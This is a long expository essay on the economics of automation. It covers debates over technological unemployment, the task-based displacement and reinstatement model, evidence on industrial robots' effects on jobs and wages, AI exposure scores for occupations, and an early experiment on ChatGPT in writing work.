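Pay can also fall while employment recovers. In Autor's example, a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Workers who change jobs can also lower wages in the occupations they enter. Between 1999 and 2007, US employment grew faster in low-paid manual and service occupations than in any other group, yet real wages in the lowest-paid occupations fell. Autor's "strong hunch" is that people who had lost routine middle-income jobs moved into this work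 and competed for it. If he is right, workers moved to other jobs as the argument requires, but their move lowered pay.

Some economists who accepted the argument still expected technology to cause considerable harm along the way. In 1964 President Johnson appointed a commission on automation, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission also recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family and government jobs for people who could not find other work.

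### Leontief's horses

In all the historical cases, the machines could not do most of the new work. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought computers would change this. In 1982 he wrote that machines were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming before tractors replaced them all.

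Leontief had already used horses to criticise the standard measure of productivity, output per worker. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) describes a farm sector whose harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses. Output per horse rises, although the remaining horses have gained nothing from the change. In the same way, rising output per worker does not prove that machines are helping workers.

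The number of horses in the US fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Leontief's prediction of a similar decline for workers looked plausible in 1982, when unemployment was above 10%, but the rate has generally been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Unlike horses, people can also learn new trades, own the machines and vote to tax them.

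Mokyr and his co-authors give a more general reply, based on comparative advantage. They consider it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over people in everything. They are right that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, because it depends on what each party does relatively best. But machines could still be better than people at every task in absolute terms.

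Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or do 100 repairs, while a person can write one report or do five repairs. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs and will always have something useful to do. But if the machine costs $20 an hour to hire, it does five repairs for $1, so nobody will pay the person more than $1 an hour. The wage would be higher if machines were scarce and expensive, and would fall as they became cheaper. Comparative advantage therefore supports the claim that people will have work, but it does not show that they can live on the pay.

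Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a response to Mokyr and his co-authors, repeats Leontief's point that earlier machines replaced physical labor, whereas the new ones replace mental labor, which leaves people fewer kinds of jobs to move into.

### The dissenters of 2011 to 2014

Doubts about the argument became more prominent after the financial crisis, when US companies were earning good profits and buying equipment but hiring few people. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published a short e-book on the subject in 2011. In it they quoted the technology journalist Farhad Manjoo, who had written that "most economists aren't taking these worries very seriously".

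Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), summarizing their book *Race Against The Machine*, described three existing explanations for high unemployment. One blamed weak demand, another a slowdown in innovation, and the third, the "end of work" view, too much innovation. They thought weak demand was part of the cause and rejected the idea that innovation had slowed. They agreed with the end-of-work writers that computers were changing employment deeply, but were "not as pessimistic", because some human skills had become more valuable than ever. They argued that technology was now advancing faster than skills and institutions could adapt, leaving many people behind.

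They also challenged the premise that people spend the savings from automation. In a passage that Econlib excerpted in October 2011, they argued that if new technology raises skilled people's incomes and lowers everyone else's, total demand may fall. Skilled people may save the extra money or take more leisure, while others lose their jobs and stop looking for work.

The book's evidence was weaker than its argument. For instance, the book reported that sales workers per $1 million of output fell by 14% between 1995 and 2002. That shows only that each sale needed less labour, which both sides already accepted.

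In December 2012, Paul Krugman argued instead in *Robots and robber barons* (Krugman, 2012) that innovation could hurt large numbers of workers, perhaps even workers in general, and that economists had known this since Ricardo. Profits had grown as a share of US income while labour's share shrank, and even recent college graduates had stagnant incomes. He proposed two causes, technology that favours capital and growing monopoly power, but said he did not know how much either explained. He described his change of view in a blog post that week, quoted in Angry Bear's *Paul Krugman changes his mind on impacts of automation*. Twenty years earlier, the split between capital and labour had not looked like a big issue to him, and economists had concentrated on the gap between graduates and everyone else. If capital was now the winner, he wrote, better education would do little to reduce inequality.

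The most formal challenge came from Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia and Laurence Kotlikoff of Boston University. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, thought economists resisted the Luddites partly out of mathematical habit. The standard production function, called Cobb-Douglas, is easy to work with, but in it any technical improvement makes every kind of worker more productive. They used a different one. Unskilled workers and machines produce an intermediate good, which firms combine with skilled labour to make the final product. Better machines then lower the unskilled wage if

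ε(machines, unskilled) > ε(intermediate good, skilled) ÷ θ

Each ε measures how easily firms can substitute one input for the other, and θ is skilled labour's share of income. In words, unskilled pay falls when machines substitute well for unskilled workers and poorly for skilled ones.

The model also follows successive generations, each of which starts out unskilled and saves part of its wages to buy skills and machines for later life. In the worked example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive, and the unskilled wage drops from 5.10 to 2.53. People who are already old do very well because they own the machines and the skills. The young can save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and skills to work with. Every later generation is worse off than before, even though the economy produces more in total.

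Sachs and Kotlikoff assumed full employment throughout, so their result is only about pay and is not evidence of job losses. They also showed that a government could make every generation better off by taxing some of the windfall that goes to the old. Their result depends on parameter values they chose for illustration. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that in some versions of the model a small improvement in robots does lasting harm, while a large one raises welfare in the long run.

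These economists doubted that the gains would reach ordinary workers, and the long-run employment argument had never included a claim that they would. None of the economists predicted that most people would be permanently out of work.

### Two replies in 2015

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published the articles by Autor and by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth in its summer 2015 issue. Mokyr and his co-authors pointed out that fear of machines tends to spread when the economy is weak, as it did in the 1930s, and that people then blame technology for what may be a shortage of demand. They also argued that if someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be so wrong about machinery and the demand for labour, modern economists should be careful about predicting the end of work. This is a good argument for modesty, though it applies equally to confident predictions that work will continue. Yet they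 called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different for large parts of the labour market, and said that some workers might need the government to supplement their wages.

Autor argued that commentators overlook the tasks that remain after automation, which usually become more valuable when a machine does the rest of the job better or more cheaply. He illustrated this with Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Strengthening one link in a chain achieves little while many others are weak, but it achieves a great deal when that link, which in many workplaces is a person, is the only weak one left.

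He also offered a test of whether computers had begun to replace highly skilled workers, whose employment growth had slowed after 2000. If they had, companies should have been spending heavily on computers and software, but in early 2014 such investment was 3.5% of US output, about the same as in 1995. The test was reasonable at the time. It would be less reassuring now that technology companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on AI infrastructure, although spending on data centres does not show that companies are replacing staff.

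Autor noted that the real threat in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model is bad government, because an appropriate tax on capital fixes the problem. He accepted that if machines made human labour superfluous, the difficulty would be deciding who owned the resulting wealth. He didn't think this was close, because computers still struggled with tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense. The main disagreement in 2015 was therefore about what machines would soon be able to do, a subject on which economists had no special expertise.

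### Which premises survived

Evidence from the rest of the decade supported the premise that employment recovers. US unemployment fell to 3.5% by late 2019, its lowest level in about fifty years, so weak demand probably explains most of the joblessness that prompted Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book. The fall in unemployment is also evidence against the idea that saving by the rich would keep total spending too low, at least at the pace of automation in those years.

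Krugman's worry about labour's share of income has held up better, because that share has since fallen to a record low. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline technology caused.

Later economists no longer assumed that extra spending creates work for people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, whether it does depends on how quickly new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

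Autor's judgment of the technology has held up least well. In 2015 he described machine-learning tools as "typically only so-so", citing an IBM computer that had named Toronto as a US city. AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies. In a February 2026 paper, Autor, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also of MIT, accepted that AI could replace experts in some cases. They still thought it would help experts more often than replace them, because a tool has to be nearly flawless to work alone but can be useful to an expert long before that. This argument depends on AI remaining unreliable, and its developers are trying to make it more reliable.

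## Jobs as bundles of tasks: displacement, new tasks and the evidence from robots

The standard theory of technology and pay was little help in the 2015 debate because it distinguished between types of worker without distinguishing between the tasks they did. Between 2003 and 2019 a small group of economists, several of them at MIT, developed an alternative that divides jobs into tasks and models how pay changes when machines take over some of them.

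### What the older theory left out

The older theory was skill-biased technical change, the idea that new technology raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of others. Economists used it to explain why the gap in pay between American graduates and other workers widened after about 1980, even though the number of graduates was growing. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy gave the idea its usual form in 1992:

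ln(graduate wage ÷ other wage) = ((σ − 1) ÷ σ) × ln(A_H ÷ A_L) − (1 ÷ σ) × ln(H ÷ L)

H and L are the numbers of graduates and other workers, A_H and A_L are their productivity, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute one group for the other. Katz and Murphy put σ at about 1.4. At that value, a 10% rise in the ratio of graduates to other workers lowers graduates' relative pay by nearly 7%, and a 10% rise in their relative productivity raises it by about 3%. The pay gap widens when technology increases the relative demand for graduates faster than their relative supply grows.

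The formula fits the pay gap between the two groups well, but it fits the level of pay less well. Under the formula, technical progress raises everyone's wage when σ is above 1, because graduates with better tools produce more and need other people to work with them. Yet by Autor's estimate, the real earnings of American men who had not finished high school fell by 22% between 1980 and 2012.

The theory also did not fit the decline of middle-paid jobs. If technology favours skill, employment should grow fastest in the best-paid occupations and slowest in the worst-paid. In 2007 Maarten Goos and Alan Manning reported that in Britain employment had grown in both the best-paid and worst-paid occupations but shrunk in those in between. Other economists found much the same in the US and elsewhere in Europe, and economists call this pattern job polarisation.

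Both facts were easier to explain if technology could take work away from people as well as make them more productive. Neither refuted the theory, though. Weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage, for example, could account for some of the fall in pay at the bottom.

### Routine work

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. They sorted tasks in two ways, by whether they were routine and by whether they were mental or manual:

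| | Routine | Not routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others: computers make people more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: computers make little difference |

Bookkeepers, clerks and machine operators mostly do routine work and mostly earn middling wages. Cleaners and managers, at opposite ends of the pay scale, do little of it. So a technology that replaces routine work will reduce middle-wage employment, even though it has no bias for or against skill. Using US data on the tasks in each occupation, the three economists calculated that changes in tasks could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would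 miss.

Acemoglu and Autor built a general model around this idea in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, a 2011 handbook chapter. They defined a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's ability to do various tasks. Their model has workers of low, medium and high skill, and tasks that range from simple to complex. Each group does the tasks at which it is relatively best, so medium-skilled workers do those in the middle. If machines take over some of those middle tasks, medium-skilled workers have to move into simpler or harder work. Their pay falls relative to that of high-skilled workers, and can also fall in absolute terms.

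The rule that computers need explicit instructions described the computers of the time. Legal writing, a 2003 example of work that computers would only assist, is now a common use of language models. The task approach still applies because it only requires a boundary between the tasks machines do and the tasks people do, wherever that boundary lies.

### The model in symbols

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo let that boundary move and let new tasks appear. The simplest version has one kind of worker. Tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, so the total length is always 1, and people's advantage over machines increases along the line. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest, a stretch of length N − I.

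Suppose buyers spend the same amount on every task. People then receive a fraction N − I of all spending, which is the labour share. If output is Y and there are L workers, total pay is (N − I) × Y, and the wage is

W = (N − I) × Y ÷ L

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers produces $10,000 a day. Its tasks are numbered from 0 to 1, and machines do those up to 0.4. The labour share is 0.6, so each worker earns $60. New machines then take over the tasks from 0.4 to 0.5.

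| | Labour share | Output per day | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | $10,000 | $60 |
| After, output unchanged | 0.5 | $10,000 | $50 |
| After, output up 10% | 0.5 | $11,000 | $55 |
| After, output up 20% | 0.5 | $12,000 | $60 |
| After, output up 30% | 0.5 | $13,000 | $65 |

The fall from $60 to $50 is the displacement effect, which is the loss in wages when people do a smaller share of the tasks, before any gain in output. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Cheaper production raises output, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. A 10% rise in output restores $5 of the $10 loss. Wages rise overall only if output grows by more than 20%, because 0.6 ÷ 0.5 is 1.2.

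New tasks have a third effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Suppose people start doing new tasks, from 1 to 1.1, and the simplest tasks, from 0 to 0.1, become obsolete. N rises to 1.1, so the labour share returns to 0.6. With output at $11,000, the wage is $66. The reinstatement effect always raises the labour share, which the productivity effect alone cannot do.

The example assumes that wages adjust so that everyone keeps a job. If a minimum wage held pay at $60 while output rose to $11,000, the $5,500 left for wages would pay fewer than 92 people.

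In this version of the model, the gain in output depends on how much cheaper machines are than people at the newly automated tasks. If machines cost 30% less, automating a tenth of all tasks raises output by no more than about 4%, and the wage falls to about $52. For output to rise by the 20% needed to keep the wage from falling, machines would have to cost about a sixth as much as people. The wage therefore falls most when machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

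That calculation holds the stock of machines fixed. If investors instead keep adding machines for as long as they can earn the usual return, automation raises the wage, though the labour share still falls. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, so when firms switch tasks from expensive people to cheaper machines, wages have to rise until costs match prices again. In the model with one kind of worker, automation therefore lowers average pay only while capital is scarce or slow to accumulate. With several kinds of worker, the group whose tasks were automated can still lose permanently.

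### Estimating the effects for the whole US economy

Nobody observes N or I directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, inferred changes in them from the labour share of each US industry. After accounting for changes in wages and the cost of capital, they counted any remaining fall in the share as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and reinstatement raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017 displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly. If these figures are right, the optimists of 2015 described the earlier period accurately, but the jobs that followed automation after the war depended on new tasks, which were created more slowly after 1987.

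### Counting robots

Industrial robots offered a more direct test because the International Federation of Robotics counts them by country and industry. It defines a robot as a machine that runs automatically, does several kinds of task and can be reprogrammed, which includes welding arms but not looms, lifts or conveyor belts.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used these data first, comparing industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Industries that installed more robots might have grown faster anyway, so Graetz and Michaels also predicted robot use from the tasks common in each industry before robots spread. In *Robots at Work* (2018), the published version of their study, they estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. In *robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, they put this at about one-sixth of all productivity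 growth in these countries.

Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. In their 2015 working paper, they also reported higher wages and some evidence of fewer hours for middle-skilled workers. They noted in the World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015) that the effects of robots differed from those of computers, which had mainly hurt middle-skilled workers. They also found no significant effect on the labour share, which is hard to reconcile with the task model because displacement should lower that share.

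Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared places within the US instead. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, and predicted how many robots each would receive from its mix of industries. If a fifth of a zone's jobs are in car making, and carmakers nationally install 50 robots per thousand workers, the zone's predicted exposure is ten robots per thousand workers. To exclude causes specific to the US, Acemoglu and Restrepo based the predictions on robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the US.

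Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The losses were largest in manufacturing and routine manual work, but construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs because people who had lost income spent less locally. Zones that later received many robots had followed similar trends to the rest from 1970 to 1990, which is evidence that robots caused the losses, rather than an older decline.

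*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but regions gained about two jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as cleaning, security and IT. Total employment did not change significantly.

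German workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a new and better-paid role. The burden fell on young people who would otherwise have started in a factory, though more of them went to university. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed with their employer did well, while those who had to leave lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover.

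### Why the totals disagree

Graetz and Michaels compare industries, so if a car plant automates and a nearby restaurant closes, they do not count the restaurant's lost jobs against robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo include such losses because they compare local areas. They estimate that about two-thirds of the fall in labour demand in an affected area came from businesses that depend on local customers.

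Comparing places has the opposite weakness. Robots in Detroit also make cars cheaper in Denver, and a benefit that every zone shares disappears from the comparison, so the local losses overstate the national one. To correct for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo added a model of trade between zones and assumed, among other things, that robots cut the cost of a task by 30% and do the work of three people. They estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, or about 400,000 in all, and that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%. They advise more caution about these national figures than about the local ones.

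Differences between the countries probably also matter. Dauth and colleagues found about half as much displacement in Germany as in the US, and it was concentrated where unions were weaker. Firing costs also gave German employers a reason to retrain workers. Germany exports many of its cars, so cheaper production could increase foreign sales. Nearly all the offsetting jobs came from regions where carmakers installed robots.

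The German offset is uncertain, however. The team also reported more cautious margins of error, which account for the tendency of regions with similar industries to do well or badly together. With those margins, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is clearly different from zero in the team's fullest model. The best estimate is that the two cancel out, but the data are also consistent with a moderate net loss or gain.

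Studies of individual firms usually report the most favourable effects of robots. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots raised output by roughly 15% and employment by 4% compared with similar firms, and that their labour share fell by about 5 percentage points. But adopters often grow by taking customers from rivals, so employment can rise in every firm that buys robots and still fall in the industry as a whole.

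The Dutch data also follow individual workers from 2009 to 2020. Hourly pay fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as those in routine blue-collar jobs, and rose by 3.4% for their colleagues. However, firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential. Once Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same people over time, the effects shrank to a loss of 1% and a gain of 1.5%. The task model predicts this pattern, but the effects are modest.

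### Later replications and revisions

Every headline result has since weakened or changed. In *Robots at work?* (2024), Karim Bekhtiar, Benjamin Bittschi and Richard Sellner rechecked the findings of Graetz and Michaels without the industries that hardly use robots, and concluded that the effect on labour productivity was about half as large. Much of the original result therefore came from comparing factories with sectors that differ from them in many other ways. An earlier version of the paper found no gain in wages, and no effects at all in data for 2008 to 2015.

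The American estimates have changed less when Acemoglu and Restrepo revised their own work. Their 2017 working paper estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced employment by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. The published national estimates fall within both ranges. The NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) reported 5.6 jobs lost locally per robot. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger. They suggest that some of the lost jobs came back as wages continued to fall.

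Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found a larger reversal. They studied the same 722 zones from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced employment in the earlier years and increased it in the later ones, mainly because of the car industry. Robots may have begun to help car workers. But US carmakers also nearly collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so the later job gains in car towns, relative to other towns, could come from that recovery rather than from robots.

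Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies and found that the average effect on employment was minimal. They found losses in the US, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations, and concluded that journals had favoured studies reporting lower wages. A separate review of 52 studies found an average effect on wages close to zero, according to its authors' article in the South African technology magazine Stuff.

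These averages are good evidence against large general losses but weaker evidence against displacement, because they combine firms that gained with industries and regions that lost. If the displacement and productivity effects were both real and similar in size, one would expect an average near zero.

### What changed in economics

With equal spending on every task, output in the example is a Cobb-Douglas function of machines and workers, and automation lowers labour's exponent from 0.6 to 0.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff had partly blamed the Cobb-Douglas function for economists' optimism, but the task model shows that the real problem was earlier economists' assumption that this exponent was constant.

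With this framework, an economist could predict lower wages without assuming irrational firms, weak demand or a fixed amount of work. The workers in the example lose even though markets work perfectly and output rises. The same equation included the productivity effect, which supported the older optimism, so the two sides could argue about its size. The German team used Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms and method and found no net job loss. Acemoglu based his 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity on the same framework, and other economists extended it to machines that can do nearly every task.

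It is harder to say whose opinion changed. Economists can use the model without expecting losses if they believe the productivity effect usually outweighs displacement. The robot working paper came out a few months before the Chicago panel's 2017 vote on robots and long-term unemployment. But the panel had not voted on that statement before, so there is no way to tell whether the paper influenced anyone.

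### Objections

The weakest part of the framework is the measurement of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate displacement and reinstatement from the change in labour shares that remains after they account for wages and capital costs, so their estimates include anything else that moves the labour share. If firms gained market power and raised their profits, or unions lost bargaining power, the resulting fall in the labour share would count as displacement even if no machine had taken over a task.

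Census records are a more direct source, and according to the literature review in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), they show that most current employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence that new work appears on a large scale, but a new job title can describe an old task, and workers can take on new tasks without a change of title, as bank tellers did when they began selling loans. The records also cannot show whether new work will appear as fast in future.

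Trade is the main rival explanation for the losses in manufacturing. When a factory moves assembly to China, its American workers lose those tasks just as they would to a robot, and the labour share may fall in the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo could separate the two effects because robot adoption was only weakly related to Chinese competition across industries. By their own figures, rising imports from China lowered the share of people in work by about one percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman offered another explanation, attributing the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper capital goods, which firms bought in place of labour. This is similar to automation but does not require machines to take over any new tasks.

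Some critics doubted that occupations explain much about pay. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt argued in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013) that most of the growth in US wage inequality had happened within occupations, so the decline of middle-wage occupations could not explain it. The task approach can partly explain this, because two people with the same job title can do different tasks. In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo grouped workers by education, age, sex and other traits instead of occupation. They attributed 50 to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that had specialised in routine work in industries that automated quickly.

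Since 2022, the economics blogger Noah Smith has called the American robot result an outlier. In 2026 he added that it conflicts with a new paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. They found faster wage growth in parts of the US where birth rates had been lower, and argued that a shortage of young workers had led firms to adopt labour-saving technology. Smith objects that automation cannot have raised wages there and also be a threat to wages elsewhere.

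Strictly, the framework can explain this, because a smaller L raises the wage in its wage equation and machines that fill vacancies displace few people. But Smith is right that the framework fits either result, so a rise or fall in wages cannot test it unless economists also measure the tasks. He anticipates the reply that robots may be a special case, which he says would make the robot findings less general than they first appeared. The original study gives some support to that reading. The car industry used 38% of all industrial robots, and when Acemoglu and Restrepo ran the same tests on other kinds of information technology, which have more in common with AI, they found no loss of jobs or pay.

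## Which occupations AI can affect: exposure scores and experiments

Acemoglu and Restrepo could study robots by counting the machines that factories had installed. For most of the 2010s there was little AI to count, so researchers took lists of what people do at work, judged which tasks AI could do or speed up, and used these judgements to give each occupation an exposure score. Journalists often report the scores as forecasts of job losses. In a 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, David Autor and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, complained that economists do the same. The complaint was fair, because several things have to happen before exposure leads to a lost job.

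### One clerk's week

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. In their main measure, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise.

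Imagine a bookkeeping clerk who spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. The scores below are illustrative.

| Task | What AI could do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers about unpaid bills | A chatbot could draft the letters | 1 |
| Recording transactions | Needs software linked to the accounts | 0.5 |
| Reconciling bank statements | Needs software linked to the bank | 0.5 |
| Compiling monthly tables | Needs software linked to the accounts | 0.5 |
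| Settling disputes with suppliers in person | Little | 0 |

The clerk's exposure is 50%. It would be 20% if the raters ignored the extra software and 80% if they counted it in full.

Her use of AI could be much lower than any of these figures. If she uses a chatbot only for the letters and halves the time they take, she saves four hours, or 10% of her week. In a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, chatbot users reported saving less, about 2.8% of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025).

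Displacement starts when software takes over recording transactions from the clerk, but she may keep her job. An office with five such clerks would have 40 spare hours a week, so the manager could dismiss one of them, take on more clients, or have the clerks investigate why customers pay late.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known exposure score, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), predates language models. Working with machine-learning researchers at Oxford, Frey and Osborne labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

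They then described 702 occupations by nine traits from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The traits covered delicate physical work, originality and dealing with people, which they expected to remain hard to automate. They used a statistical model to estimate how the traits related to the 70 marks, and from this calculated a probability of automation for every occupation.

On this measure, 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought machines might take over these occupations within "perhaps a decade or two". Drivers, office support staff and factory workers were mostly at high risk, and managers, teachers, health professionals and scientists at low risk. The risk was much lower in occupations with higher pay and more graduates.

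When Frey and Osborne hid half of the marks from the model, it reproduced them well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means their judgements were consistent, but not that they were right about the technology. They also said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace, a caveat that most people who repeated the 47% figure left out.

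### The 9% reply

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had put the chance of automation at 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 92% for retail salespeople. But only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

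Arntz and her co-authors used an international survey in which workers describe their own tasks. They estimated from the American answers which tasks were associated with a high Frey-Osborne score, then calculated each worker's risk of automation. Only 9% of American workers had a risk above 70%. The average for 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz and colleagues reported that scoring whole occupations with the same data gives 38% instead of 9%, so the difference comes from scoring each worker's own tasks.

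The 9% figure is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne's estimate than it looks. Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so their result depends on the same opinions about what machines can do. Their method also tends to pull estimates towards the middle, because a regression's predictions are less spread out than the data behind them. When they scored whole occupations, most workers had either a very high or a very low risk. Scoring workers individually moved many of the high-risk workers below the 70% threshold, but workers below it can still be at substantial risk. A later OECD paper, summarised by the Center for Jobs, put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would bring the total back to nearly half.

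Arntz and her co-authors were more convincing when they argued that even the 9% was not a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and the technology itself creates some demand for labour. Like Frey and Osborne, they expected low-skilled workers to bear most of the costs of adjustment.

### The ranking reverses

Language models are good at writing and programming but can't do physical work such as bricklaying. Eloundou and her co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, used human raters and GPT-4 to score 19,265 tasks for exposure to language models. They estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed, as were those that relied on writing and programming. Occupations that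 relied on science and critical thinking were less exposed.

The human raters judged that a language model alone would affect more than half the tasks of only 3% of workers, but that additional software, which did not exist yet, and other generative models could raise this to 49%. That figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47%, but the two cover different workers and different outcomes. Halving the time a task takes is a much weaker condition than automating a whole occupation.

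The scoring is also rough. For example, it rated barbers as fairly exposed. The raters knew the models well but not most of the occupations, and human and GPT-4 ratings agreed on only about two-thirds of tasks.

The reversal began before ChatGPT. *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity* (Orrell and Veldran 2024), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, lists three sets of scores from 2018 to 2020 that already ranked many educated white-collar jobs among the most exposed. Schaal (2025) later found the highest exposure in management, science and engineering. His paper, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier to automate than movement and perception.

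| Scores | What they measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Chance that machines could do the whole occupation | Transport, office support, factory work | Management, science, education, health |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | The same, estimated for each worker | Less educated workers | Highly educated workers |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Share of tasks that a language model could do in half the time | Better-paid jobs, information processing | Manufacturing, farming, mining |
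| Schaal, 2025 | How well tasks suit current AI | Management, science, engineering | Maintenance, farming, construction |

Frey and Osborne assumed that creative work would stay hard to automate for decades and that robots would soon become cheap and dexterous. Managers and scientists moved from one end of the exposure ranking to the other mainly because researchers revised those assumptions. The focus of the Chicago polls shifted to high-skilled workers in the year Eloundou and her co-authors published their scores, but ChatGPT may well have prompted the change.

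### Two early tests of chatbots at work

The first large studies of people using language models appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, in January and February 2023. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupation graded the work without knowing who had used AI, and better grades earned larger bonuses.

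On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those with it took 11 minutes (40%) less, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The gap between good and bad writers also narrowed. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Among people with ChatGPT, those with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades saved time but got no better.

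The gap between writers seems to have narrowed largely because they were handing in ChatGPT's work. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent only a few minutes doing so. Editing did not improve their grades, and graders rated ChatGPT's raw output as highly as the work of the people using it. Noy and Zhang accepted that ChatGPT could be seen as either displacing the writers or helping them. They also pointed out that the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company.

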